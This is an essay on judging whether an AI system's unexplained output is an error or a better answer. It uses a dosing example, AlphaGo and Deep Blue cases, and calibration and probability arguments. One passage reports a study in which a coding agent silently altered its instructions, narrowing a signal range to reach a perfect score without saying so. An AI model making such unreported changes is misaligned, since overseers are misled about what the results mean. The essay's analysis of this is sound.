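# Deference to an AI system's unexplained changes: how to decide whether an unexpected output is an error or a better answer

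## What makes an unexplained change hard to judge?

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its answer in place of one's own. People defer to doctors, lawyers and pocket calculators, usually without much thought. Deferring is harder when a capable system returns something the user did not expect and the user cannot see how it reached that answer. The output may be a mistake, or it may correct a mistake the user has just made, and the two cases can look the same to the user.

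Suppose a pharmacist enters a plan to give a patient 40 mg of a drug a day into a hospital's AI system, and the system changes the dose to 20 mg without giving a reason. On plans of this kind, the system is right 95% of the time and the pharmacist 80%, where the right dose is the one a panel of specialists would choose after seeing the whole chart. The screen would show the same 20 mg if, for example, the pharmacist had missed a lab result showing that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, or if the system had used the patient's weight from last year or another patient's weight.

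The 20 mg is an *unexpected output*, meaning an answer, edit or action by a system that differs from what a competent person expected. The pharmacist's *prior* is what she believed before she saw the output, and how strongly she believed it. Here, she was fairly sure of 40 mg. She *overrules* the system if she keeps or restores her own answer instead of accepting its output, which many studies call an override. A system's *track record* is the measured share of its outputs that were right on cases like this one.

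The 95% is a track record across every plan of this kind, including the many on which she and the system agree, so it is not the chance that 20 mg is right when they disagree. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) makes a stronger claim about algorithms that read retinal scans: a good score across a population entails nothing about whether the system has classified this patient correctly. That is true as a matter of logic, but the score can still be evidence about the patient. A pharmacist who learned that the real figure was 50% would have good reason to be less confident in the 20 mg.

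### Two mistakes and four responses

She can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a better answer. Researchers call these over-reliance and under-reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them about as plainly as anyone could: accepting incorrect advice, and rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases by who was right at the start and whether the person then switched, which gives four outcomes. In the pharmacist's terms:

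| | She switches to 20 mg | She keeps 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| **40 mg was right** | She accepts an error (over-reliance) | She rightly relies on herself |
| **20 mg was right** | She rightly relies on the system | She rejects a better answer (under-reliance) |

The table leaves out cases where the two answers agree, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the system. It also leaves out cases where both doses are wrong, such as when the right dose is 30 mg.

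For a long time researchers worried mostly about over-reliance, such as pilots in simulators or radiologists following faulty advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that systems now outperform experts on enough tasks that the pressing question has become "What if the AI is right, but the human disagrees?" Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the two dangers as blind deference and irrational scepticism.

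People sometimes reject correct AI advice and sometimes accept wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Those percentages have different bases, so they don't show that the teams made one mistake more than twice as often as the other. Over-reliance also rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. These rates don't measure how much harm each mistake does, which for a pharmacist depends on the drug.

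She can accept the 20 mg, overrule it, check, or wait. Checking means getting evidence that bears on the dose, for instance by rereading the chart, ordering a new kidney test or calling a colleague. Waiting means committing to neither dose until something changes, which leaves the patient without the drug in the meantime.

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort the medical debate into three camps, which would have the clinician defer to the AI system, overrule it, or call in a second physician. They test each option on a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding and chronic kidney disease. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr. Parker, would give no drug and monitor closely. Calling in a second physician takes time, and treatment for a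 clot works only if it comes promptly. The second physician may also propose a third treatment, which adds to the confusion. Pozzi and colleagues observe that laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act, require that people be able to overrule an AI system but don't specify when they should.

Their own list of responses also includes suspending judgment, gathering more evidence, repeating a test and adjusting a dose. Dr. Parker might prescribe a short course of blood thinners, as a compromise between the two proposals. The pharmacist's equivalent would be 30 mg, but the analogy is weaker here because if either 20 or 40 mg is right, 30 mg is wrong. Still, it would be wrong by only 10 mg, which may be a reasonable compromise if small dosing errors with that drug do little harm. A compromise looks better once a check has shown that each answer was based on only part of the relevant information.

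### The missing test

If a colleague had crossed out the 40, the pharmacist would have asked why. If the answer was "The kidney results got much worse on Tuesday", she would check the lab page. If it was "I thought this was the man in bed six", she would know the change was a mistake. Professionals routinely ask each other for reasons. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, describes how two physicians who disagree explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's errors and blind spots. According to the arguments it collects, an algorithm cannot adequately justify its output in this way, so the physician does not know how much weight to give that output.

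Human experts can be opaque too. A radiologist who recognises a lesion at a glance often cannot explain how, and colleagues accept the report anyway. Hanhart and Zohar grant this but reply that people can still question the radiologist, argue with her and hold her responsible. They also cite an ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three hospital departments where radiologists used algorithmic tools. In two of the departments, the radiologists either accepted outputs without scrutiny or dismissed them without engaging. In the third, they worked to relate the tool's output to their own judgement. They had chest CT scans, which let them scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. A single X-ray of a hand gave radiologists very little to examine further. Losing the usual test therefore seems to matter most when the person has little else to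 check the output against.

The most influential account of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the parts that bear on whether to believe the result). The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know all of them, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run so many steps so fast that "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation.

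On this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time. The 20 mg dose may be opaque to the pharmacist but less so to the engineer who built the system, and it may become less opaque to the pharmacist tomorrow, when someone opens the log. Essential opacity can't be removed by getting more information in this way.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition of opacity doesn't specify which elements are relevant. If a simulation is described coarsely, it has only a few elements, and a scientist can read off their results, so it is not opaque. Nobody can know all the elements in a description that goes down to single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

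The pharmacist doesn't need to see every multiplication behind the 20 mg dose, but she wants to know whether the system used the kidney result and whether that result changed the dose. A system that let her find out those two things would already be much less opaque to her, even if nearly all of its arithmetic stayed hidden.

### Why the reason is missing

Sometimes nobody explains an AI system's output. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a hypothetical case in which a woman of 58 arrives at an emergency department tired and mildly confused, and an AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hours later she is in septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, which kept her pulse down, and the model gave heavy weight to a fast pulse. Afterwards the clinicians cannot work out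 why the system discounted her confusion, and the vendor, citing trade secrets, declines to tell them how the model weighs its inputs. Some of this opacity is a matter of policy, and the vendor could reduce it by disclosing more.

Disclosing the reason for a change helps less when the reason is too long to follow. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken's proof relied on a computer to show that more than 1,000 configurations each have a certain property. Beisbart writes that no one could do this by hand in a reasonable time. A reason can also be unfamiliar, such as a pattern across hundreds of chart entries that matches no concept in pharmacology.

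*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because their users lack the skills to interrogate them, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no user or developer can understand. It classifies virtually all systems trained on large datasets as opaque in both ways, at least for core aspects of how they work. If that is right, training the pharmacist would only partly help.

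The system may also state a reason that is not the real one. If the plan had come back with the line "reduced for poor kidney function", that line might have had nothing to do with how the system arrived at 20 mg. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that an apparent explanation can gain people's trust even when its content is random. The pharmacist could at least look up the patient's kidney function.

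### Answers that time settles and answers it does not

A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line or have a second program do it. A business strategy is harder to check because a company carries out one plan and never sees how the alternative would have gone. For judgments of quality, such as which of two essays is better, it is unclear whether there is even a fact to find. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar distinction within medicine, arguing that accuracy is a more sensible measure for diagnoses than for treatment recommendations.

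The pharmacist's dose falls somewhere in between. A blood test next week may show how much of the drug is in the patient's body, but if the patient does well on 20 mg, nobody finds out what 40 mg would have done. So the example needed a panel of specialists to decide what counts as "right", and a panel can be wrong or divided. Hanhart and Zohar point out that developers train and test diagnostic systems on labels that are also expert judgments and reflect the experts' disagreements.

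For a strategy or an essay, the AI system may have no track record in the strict sense, and any substitute may only measure how often people liked its output. Waiting is also of little use, because no later result will show which answer was better.

### When neither answer is wrong

The pharmacist and the system may have been answering different questions, and a small experiment with real systems shows how easily that happens. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave practically identical written instructions to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run programs on their own. The agents had to find 100 signals planted in simulated data from the Einstein Telescope, a proposed gravitational-wave detector.

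The instructions did not match the computer they were for. For example, they used a command option that the installed software lacked, and they numbered the signal files from 1 to 100 when the files on disk ran from 0 to 99. Both agents ran into three such mismatches. Codex reported each one, patched it and restarted the affected stage. Claude Code corrected all three without reporting them, and Inguglia calls these corrections silent deviations. They were unexplained changes like those the pharmacist faces, and here the changes were right and the human's plan was wrong. Anyone could confirm the file-numbering fix by listing the files.

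The next run was harder to judge. Inguglia asked for signals with strengths from 7 to 50 on a signal-to-noise scale, but the search counted a signal as found only above 8. Codex took the range literally, and one signal came out at 7.97, so it found 99 of the 100. Claude Code drew its signals from 8 upward, again without reporting the change, which guaranteed a perfect score. Inguglia doesn't consider either agent's choice an error, because the instruction didn't spell out the role of the threshold.

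That seems a fair judgment of the wording, but a reader who saw only the 100% would take it for a finding about weak signals, even though the change had removed the weakest ones. This is a single task run twice, so it cannot show how common such rereadings are. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which vague instructions can have several valid readings while the evaluator expects one. Agents did better across repeated runs once the researchers spelled out what counted as success, so some of the apparent unreliability was probably due to ambiguity in the task.

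Now suppose the hospital's form asked for a "daily dose". The pharmacist entered the patient's long-term dose, and the system returned the starting dose, which is to be doubled after a week. Both numbers are then correct. The 95% figure doesn't help her choose between them, because it measures how often the system finds the right dose when it's clear which dose is being asked for. She needs to find out whether the 20 mg is a starting dose or a long-term dose, and rechecking the kidney results won't tell her.

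The same is largely true of differences over values. In the case of the lung clot, Pozzi and colleagues note that both proposals are cautious, because the full dose guards against the clot and close monitoring guards against a bleed. The physician and the system could interpret the same scan identically and still recommend different treatments. The patient has had a bad experience with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding, and another scan would not show how much that fear should count.

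## Can you tell a mistake from a better answer by how strange it looks?

The 20 mg may simply look odd to the pharmacist. If the system had returned 38 mg, she would probably have accepted it, and if it had returned 4,000 mg, she would have called the help desk. People tend to use an answer's strangeness as a rough measure of how likely it is to be wrong.

Chess and Go offer some well-documented tests of that habit. Strong players have commented on computers' strange moves during public games, and in some cases later analysis showed whether they were right.

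### AlphaGo's slack moves

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo had learned first from records of human games and then from tens of millions of games against itself. One of its creators said, "we have no idea what moves it will come up with."

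The most famous of those moves is the 37th of game 2. Most professionals would not have considered it. Michael Redmond, a professional commenting in English, called it creative and unique. Lee took unusually long to answer. An Younggil, another professional, found the move rare and intriguing but thought Lee's reply was exquisite.

AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead. But a win is weak evidence about any one of the game's 211 moves, especially since An thought control of the game shifted several times before the endgame. The case for move 37 therefore rests largely on the opinion of professional Go players, who had not thought of the move themselves.

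Move 167 of the same game is more instructive. It seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake. They were judging it by the points it gave away, but AlphaGo chose its moves to maximise its chance of winning, and in Go a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Its developers gave the example of choosing between a line of play that wins by 20 points with a probability of 80% and one that wins by 1.5 points with a probability of 99%. AlphaGo takes the second because it cuts the risk of losing from 20% to 1%. Anyone who measures moves in points will think this is a mistake, because if a loss counts as zero, the first line is worth 16 points on average and the second about 1.5.

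An suggested that when AlphaGo plays a slack-looking move, people should perhaps read it as "a declaration of victory". This fits a report by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that in game 2 the program's own estimate had strongly favoured it from about the middle of the game, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. But a program with a safe lead may have dozens of moves that keep it safe, so An's explanation shows only that move 167 was compatible with winning, not that it was the best move on the board.

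The commentators were wrong about the goal, and the pharmacist could make the same mistake. If she chooses doses to relieve symptoms quickly and the system chooses doses that are unlikely to send the patient back to hospital, 20 mg will look too cautious to her even if the system has made no mistake. But AlphaGo had the right goal because only the win counts under the rules of Go, whereas the dosing system's goal may be the wrong one. If the pharmacist found out that the system was picking doses to shorten hospital stays, that would explain the 20 mg without making it right for the patient.

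It is also too easy to excuse a blunder by imagining a goal it would serve. A proposed goal should at least let us predict something. If AlphaGo gives away points because it is safely ahead, its slack moves should come when its estimated chance of winning is high.

### When the strange moves were bad

Lee lost the first three games. In game 4 he seemed to aim for an all-or-nothing fight, and by move 76 commentators had begun to think his position was hopeless. His next move, move 78, was a wedge in the centre of the board. Gu Li, a top Chinese professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it.

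AlphaGo answered badly on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate collapsed on move 87, and the program then played a series of very bad moves up to move 101. Lee had taken the lead by move 92. AlphaGo later resigned, as DeepMind had programmed it to do once its estimate fell below 20%.

Someone who had learned from game 2 to take the program's odd moves as signs that it was winning would have misread game 4. They could have corrected themselves by checking the program's own estimate of its chances, but only from move 87. For the eight moves before that, the estimate was still favourable although the program had already made a mistake.

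David Ormerod, who reviewed the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought the bad moves were typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program explores possible continuations and drops those that seem unpromising, so it can miss the one that matters. Ormerod was making an informed guess, because no analysis of AlphaGo's play in that stretch was available yet. The program's goal may also have contributed. A program scored only on wins gains nothing by losing by less, and once it is behind it may play moves that work only if the opponent fails to answer them.

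In game 5, AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early on, then recovered and won. Redmond speculated that it had missed the tombstone squeeze, a sequence that human players learn to recognise as a pattern but that is hard to calculate from scratch. If he was right, the professionals could see something specific that the program had missed.

Being able to say what is wrong with an output is a better reason to suspect it than never having seen one like it. A pharmacist who thinks "this is what happens when someone enters the weight in pounds" has stronger grounds for doubt than one who thinks "nobody prescribes it like this". But even a specific objection can be wrong. The commentators on move 167 objected that it gave away points, but they were judging it by the wrong goal.

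A system that is very strong on average can still fail in simple ways. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs far stronger than any human still lost to simple but unusual strategies after the researchers had tried three kinds of defence.

### Deep Blue's rook

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match by 3.5 points to 2.5. Kasparov won the first game. Deep Blue was already losing that game when, on its 44th move, it put a rook on a square where the rook did nothing to stop Kasparov's pawns. Deep Blue resigned after his reply.

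There is much better evidence that a bug produced the rook move than there is for the rest of the popular story. In that story, Kasparov took the move as a sign that the machine could calculate further ahead than he could, and the shock contributed to his losing the match.

Most retellings go back to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), in which Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, describes the bug. Campbell also told the story on the radio to Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a completely different one: "Due to a bug in the program, unfortunately, it had played a random move."

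Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the engineers, gave an earlier account in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). In the online forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the story nonsense, and another poster replied by quoting Hsu's book. Hsu wrote that the machine had selected a different rook move from the one it played. The same bug, which was related to how the program handled its clock, had earlier made a smaller version of Deep Blue give up a pawn for nothing in a training game. A colleague fixed it on the night after game 1. Both engineers say that the machine had already found a reasonable move, although in some retellings it could not find a good one and resorted to a fail-safe.

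Two people who built the machine agree about the bug, which is embarrassing for an engineer to admit, and Hsu's account predates Nate Silver's book by ten years. But both men belonged to the same team, and both accounts came out years after the match. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a report published soon after the match, mentions neither the rook move nor a bug in its account of game 1. That omission is only slight evidence against the story, because the move just hastened a loss that everyone expected.

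The evidence about Kasparov's reaction is weaker. Boyd (2015), in a radio essay, quotes Nate Silver's view that Kasparov decided "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence." ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* reports a similar remark by Silver and leaves readers to decide whether it is justified. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move, and he called his account of the move's effect on Kasparov "my theory".

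Kasparov replied to Foo through his aide, Mig Greengard, calling the idea ridiculous and saying the move had no impact on his later play. That doesn't quite settle what he thought of the move that night. A week after the match, he had described game 2 as decisive and said the machine's strong play in that game was what had left a scar.

Hyatt apparently mistook the bug for deep play, even if Kasparov never did. Another poster in the forum thread recalled that Hyatt's analysis had suggested the rook move might have been the best one the machine could find, which would have implied an extraordinarily deep search. After checking Hsu's book, Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug, but he still dismissed the claim that it had unsettled Kasparov.

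### A strong move and an unnoticed mistake

In game 2 Kasparov left pawns for Deep Blue's queen to take, a trap that computers of the time usually fell into. He expected to get active play in return. Deep Blue eventually made a quiet bishop move instead, which shut down his counterplay. Kasparov claimed that only the best players in the world could have found that move, and suggested that a human might have been choosing the machine's moves.

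Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three. At first it ranked a queen move highest, but a deeper search showed that the queen move would win material and give Kasparov a good deal in return. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that compensation.

Anyone can check much of this. Hyatt posted the machine's log, which shows the score for the queen move falling from 55 to 32 as the search went deeper, below the bishop move's 37. When he ran the position through his own program, Crafty, it made the same switch from the queen move to the bishop move. *Deep Blue's cheating move*, a ChessBase article by Albert Silver (2015), examines the position one move earlier. The leading programs of 2015 all chose the pawn capture with which Deep Blue had prepared the bishop move. Their analysis also showed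 that an immediate queen move would have been fine as long as the bishop move came next, so Deep Blue's play was very strong but not the only way to get an advantage.

The log and the later programs are therefore stronger evidence for Deep Blue's bishop move than AlphaGo's win is for its move 37. None of this evidence depends on how strange the moves looked.

Deep Blue also made a serious error at the end of game 2, and nobody at the board noticed it. Kasparov could have forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly, but he resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat write that the drawing line ran slightly deeper than the machine could search, and apparently deeper than Kasparov had looked. According to Greengard, Kasparov gave the computer "the benefit of the doubt" and assumed it would never have allowed a draw, though he might have tried for one against a human.

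Kasparov's own side thus concedes that he trusted the machine too much, and he lost half a point as a result. The strength of the machine's earlier play misled him, and the error he missed did not look strange to him. If the pharmacist only examines outputs that surprise her, she will miss mistakes of this kind.

### An ending that experts called a draw

The next case is a class of chess positions in which White has only a king and two bishops and Black has only a king and a knight. In *Brace of bishops*, a 1991 Spectator column, a player who had once won this ending recalled that in 1975 chess theory regarded it as a draw. Players had considered one of these positions, in which Black shelters in a corner, a draw for more than a hundred years. In 1981 the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed that position as unresolved but "probably a draw".

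Computers settled the question by checking every possible arrangement of the pieces. The method starts from positions where the result is certain, such as checkmate, and works backwards one move at a time until the result of every position, and the number of moves needed to reach it, is known. The two bishops win except in a few rare positions. According to NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a programmer's note on the chess program Stockfish, the win can take up to 66 moves, and the famous corner position takes 45. White needs several moves to drive Black out of the corner, and then must play precisely to stop Black from setting up the same defence in another corner.

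The Spectator's columnist admits that he had no idea of the correct strategy when he won this chess ending, and just tried to crowd the black king and knight into a corner. He describes programs that played the ending perfectly and showed their human opponents, after each move, how much closer to or further from winning the knight they were. More often, they had moved further away. In this ending, even a good player can't tell by looking whether a move that seems sensible gains or loses ground.

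The experts had searched for a win, failed to find one and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The pharmacist would be reasoning the same way if she thought, "I can't see any reason for 20 mg, so there isn't one." The strength of that inference depends on how thoroughly she has searched and whether she would recognise the reason if she saw it.

*A Database as a Second* describes how Speelman and Jan Timman adjourned a 1992 tournament game at Linares in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won. The analysis also showed him how to play, so he didn't need to take the verdict on trust.

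Even this verdict depends on the rules. Tournament players may have only 50 moves after the last capture before the game is declared a draw, which makes some of the longest wins impossible to complete. A program that ignores the limit and a player bound by it could both be right while disagreeing about whether one of those positions is a win.

### What strangeness is evidence of

When a competent person finds an output strange, the system has probably worked from a different goal or different evidence, or searched different possibilities. Move 167 looked strange because the system had a different goal, and Deep Blue's bishop move because it had searched different possibilities. In the pharmacist's case, the evidence may differ. She may have missed a lab result, or a weight may be a year out of date. Deep Blue's rook move is an exception. According to the engineers, the search had found a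 reasonable move, but a fault in the program replaced it.

She can't tell from any of this who is right. Deep Blue's analysis was better than Kasparov's when it chose the bishop move, but AlphaGo's was worse than Lee's when he played move 78. The strangeness of the 20 mg still gives her something to look into, starting with what the system was trying to achieve and which of the patient's data it used.

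The strangeness of an answer can also give her some reason to doubt it. How much doubt it justifies depends on how often right and wrong answers look equally strange to someone with her training. In extreme cases, she hardly needs to consider this. If 4,000 mg would kill the patient, the dose is a mistake under any goal a hospital could have, just as an illegal move in a game is a mistake whatever the player's plan.

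The result of a game is weak evidence of whether a strange move in it was a mistake. AlphaGo won game 5 after a bad mistake. Deep Blue won game 2 although it had given Kasparov a chance to draw, and it would almost certainly have lost game 1 even without the bug.

These famous cases are also unrepresentative, so counting them can't show whether strange outputs are usually right or usually wrong. People remember move 37 because it was both surprising and good, but they don't hear about strange moves that were merely bad in games nobody watched. The rook move became famous along with the tale of a champion who mistook it for genius, which is the part of the story with the weakest support. To find out how often strange outputs are right, someone would have to review all the disagreements in an ordinary run of work, including the dull ones.

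## When you and the system disagree, how likely is it that the system is right?

Of 1,000 treatment plans of the kind the pharmacist writes, the system gets the dose right on 950 and she gets it right on 800. If their errors are independent, meaning she is just as likely to err whether the system is right or wrong, then both are right on 760 plans, the system alone is right on 190, she alone is right on 40, and both are wrong on 10.

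They agree on the 760 plans, so those can't help her decide about the 20 mg. If they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on the other 240. The system is right on 190 of these (79%) and she is right on 40 (17%). On the last 10 (4%), neither chose the right dose. The system's accuracy is lower here than its overall 95% because most of its correct answers were on plans that she also got right.

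### The formula

The same count works for any pair of accuracies. Call the system's accuracy on such cases *a* and the person's *h*, and let *d* be the chance that two wrong answers differ from each other. The system alone is right with probability a(1 − h), and the person alone with probability h(1 − a). Both are wrong, with different answers, with probability d(1 − a)(1 − h). There is no other way to disagree, so:

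P(system right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a) + d(1 − a)(1 − h)]

d depends mostly on how many wrong answers are available. If only two doses are possible, two wrong answers must be the same, so d is 0. If many are possible, wrong answers will usually differ and d will be close to 1, unless something leads both parties to the same mistake. In the pharmacist's case d matters little, because setting it to 0 only raises the system's chance of being right from 79% to 83%.

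The system is more likely to be right than the person exactly when a is greater than h, because a(1 − h) = a − ah and h(1 − a) = h − ah. This doesn't depend on d or require the errors to be independent. However the errors overlap, the plans that only the system gets right outnumber those that only the pharmacist gets right by 950 − 800 = 150.

The other figures do depend on whether their errors are independent. Suppose the pharmacist and the system struggle with the same difficult patients, so both are wrong on 40 plans instead of 10, still with different answers. The system alone is then right on 160 plans and the pharmacist alone on 10. When they disagree, the system's chance of being right is 76%, hardly different from before, but hers drops to 5%, and the chance that both are wrong rises to 19%. She then has more reason to consider a third dose than to defend the 40 mg.

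When the two disagree, the system's answer can be more likely to be right than the person's and still probably be wrong. If the system is right 55% of the time and the person 50%, they err independently, and their wrong answers always differ, the system is right in only 38% of their disagreements.

### How sure she is, and how often she is then right

The 80% is the pharmacist's average, and she may know more about this patient than she usually does. Suppose she was 99% sure of 40 mg before the screen showed 20 mg. We use her earlier confidence because the formula counts the system's answer separately. If she is right 99% of the time when she is this sure, h is 0.99 and the system's chance of being right falls to 16%. But if people who say they are 99% sure are right only 90% of the time, h is 0.90 and the system's chance is 66%.

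| How often she is right on such cases | System right | Pharmacist right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (her average) | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 99% (as sure as she feels, and justified) | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 90% (feels 99% sure, but overconfident) | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

She feels equally sure in the last two rows. Only her calibration differs, which is how closely her stated confidence matches the share of her answers that prove right, and that difference reverses the conclusion. If the system is right 95% of the time, she is more likely to be right than the system only if she is right more than 95% of the time when she feels this sure.

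In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked each of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the pharmacist were no better than that when she felt certain, h would be at most 0.75, and the system would be right in at least 83% of their disagreements.

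There is no good reason to assume the officials' exact figures apply to the pharmacist. The officials were answering survey questions quickly, many of them presumably about matters outside their daily work, and Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition rather than of real decisions. He also cites contrary evidence from Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them systematically underconfident. A pharmacist who said she was 90% sure but was right 97% of the time would defer to the system too often.

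Still, the officials were experienced and had strong reasons to judge uncertainty well, and all nineteen groups were overconfident. Friedman suggests that a lack of explicit feedback may be part of the cause. Officials who spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been did measurably better, almost entirely because they became more cautious. A pharmacist who has never compared her confidence with her results is probably less reliable than she feels. According to a summary of older calibration research quoted on the blog Daily Speculations, overconfidence also grows with the difficulty of the task. If that holds for doses too, her confidence is least reliable on hard plans, and hard plans are probably overrepresented among her disagreements with a good system.

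Her estimate may also depend on how she words the question. Friedman gave some officials a statement, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and gave others its opposite. The average probabilities they assigned to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If the pharmacist asks herself only "Is 40 mg right?", her estimate may well be too high. She could instead divide 100% among 40 mg, 20 mg and every other dose, preferably before she sees the system's answer.

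### Which cases to count

Both accuracies must be measured on the same cases, and those cases must resemble the one at hand. The 16% in the second row of the table may therefore be misleading, because it combines the pharmacist's accuracy on plans she feels sure about with the system's accuracy on all plans. The plans she feels sure about are probably easier than average, and the system may also be more accurate on them. If it is right on 99.9% of them and she is right on 99%, the system's chance of being right when they disagree is 91%. But if she is sure because of information the system doesn't have, such as something the patient told her an hour ago, the system's accuracy on those plans may be no higher than on all plans, or even lower.

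Average accuracy is especially misleading about rare cases. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans are routine and 100 are for patients with kidney disease. The system is right on 890 of the routine plans and 60 of the kidney plans, so its overall accuracy is still 95%. The pharmacist is right on 80% of each group. Among the kidney patients, a is 0.60 and h is 0.80, so when the two disagree, the system is right only 23% of the time and the pharmacist 62%.

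She can't solve the problem by narrowing the group to patients exactly like hers, because soon no patients would be left. The features worth separating out are those likely to change how often she or the system makes a mistake, such as kidney disease, a missing weight, a newly approved drug or a recent software update. Even then, the narrower the group, the less anyone knows about accuracy within it.

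A system that has been right on ten of eleven kidney patients may be excellent on kidney patients or quite ordinary, because so short a record proves little. Richard Price, who brought Thomas Bayes's essay on probability to the Royal Society in 1763, calculated how little. If all we know of an event is that it happened in ten trials out of eleven, there is only about a 1 in 13 chance that the true odds in its favour lie between nine to one and eleven to one. After 100 successes and 10 failures, the chance is still just over 1 in 4, and it takes 1,000 successes and 100 failures to raise it to just over 2 in 3.

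Price also warned against applying experience to cases that are not alike. His example, borrowed from Locke, was a king of Siam who refused to believe Europeans when they told him that water freezes in the cold. The king's experience of water may have been extensive and consistent, but it all came from a warm country. A pharmacist who has never seen a patient need 20 mg is in the same position if she has never treated a patient with this combination of drugs.

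The most useful record, if there is one, is of past disagreements. If the hospital's panel reviewed 240 of them and found the system right in 190, she could put the chance that it is right this time at about 79%, without estimating a or h or assuming anything about independence. She would still want to know how many of the 240 involved kidney patients, and how often the system was right when she had been as sure as she is now.

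### How probable would this answer be if the system had erred?

The calculation so far uses only the fact that the system's answer differs from hers, so it gives the same result for 20 mg, 38 mg and 4,000 mg. David Hume and Price disagreed in the eighteenth century about how much an answer's improbability should count against the source that gives it.

In "Of Miracles" (1748), Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that they usually tell the truth, so the force of testimony "varies with the experience" (Renascence Editions online text). If someone told him they had seen a dead man return to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the event had really happened. He would accept the testimony only if its being false would be more miraculous than the event itself.

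Hume accepted that testimony can establish some strange events. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, he thought philosophers should accept that it happened and look for the cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, stayed buried for a month and then reigned for three more years, he would believe that someone had faked her death.

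When only two answers are possible, his maxim amounts to comparing a with h. The chance that the system is wrong is 1 − a, and the chance the pharmacist gave to 20 mg beforehand is 1 − h. She should think the system more likely to be right when a is greater than h, because its error would then be more surprising than her own.

*The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the last of Price's *Four Dissertations* (1767) as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's argument. Price pointed out that almost everything we learn from other people was very improbable before they told us. Any particular order of lottery results is extremely unlikely, yet we believe an ordinary report of the draw. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man killed by lightning. Each event is rarer than a mistake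 in the newspaper, so under Hume's maxim we should reject all nine stories, although by assumption six are true.

Laplace explained in 1814 why the lottery report is believable, using a witness who misreports one draw in ten. Someone draws one of 1,000 numbers from an urn, and the witness announces 79. In 10,000 draws, 79 comes up about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. He misreports about 999 of the other 9,990 draws, but he has 999 wrong numbers to choose from each time, so he falsely announces 79 only about once. When he announces 79, he is therefore right 9 times in 10, although the chance of drawing 79 was one in 1,000.

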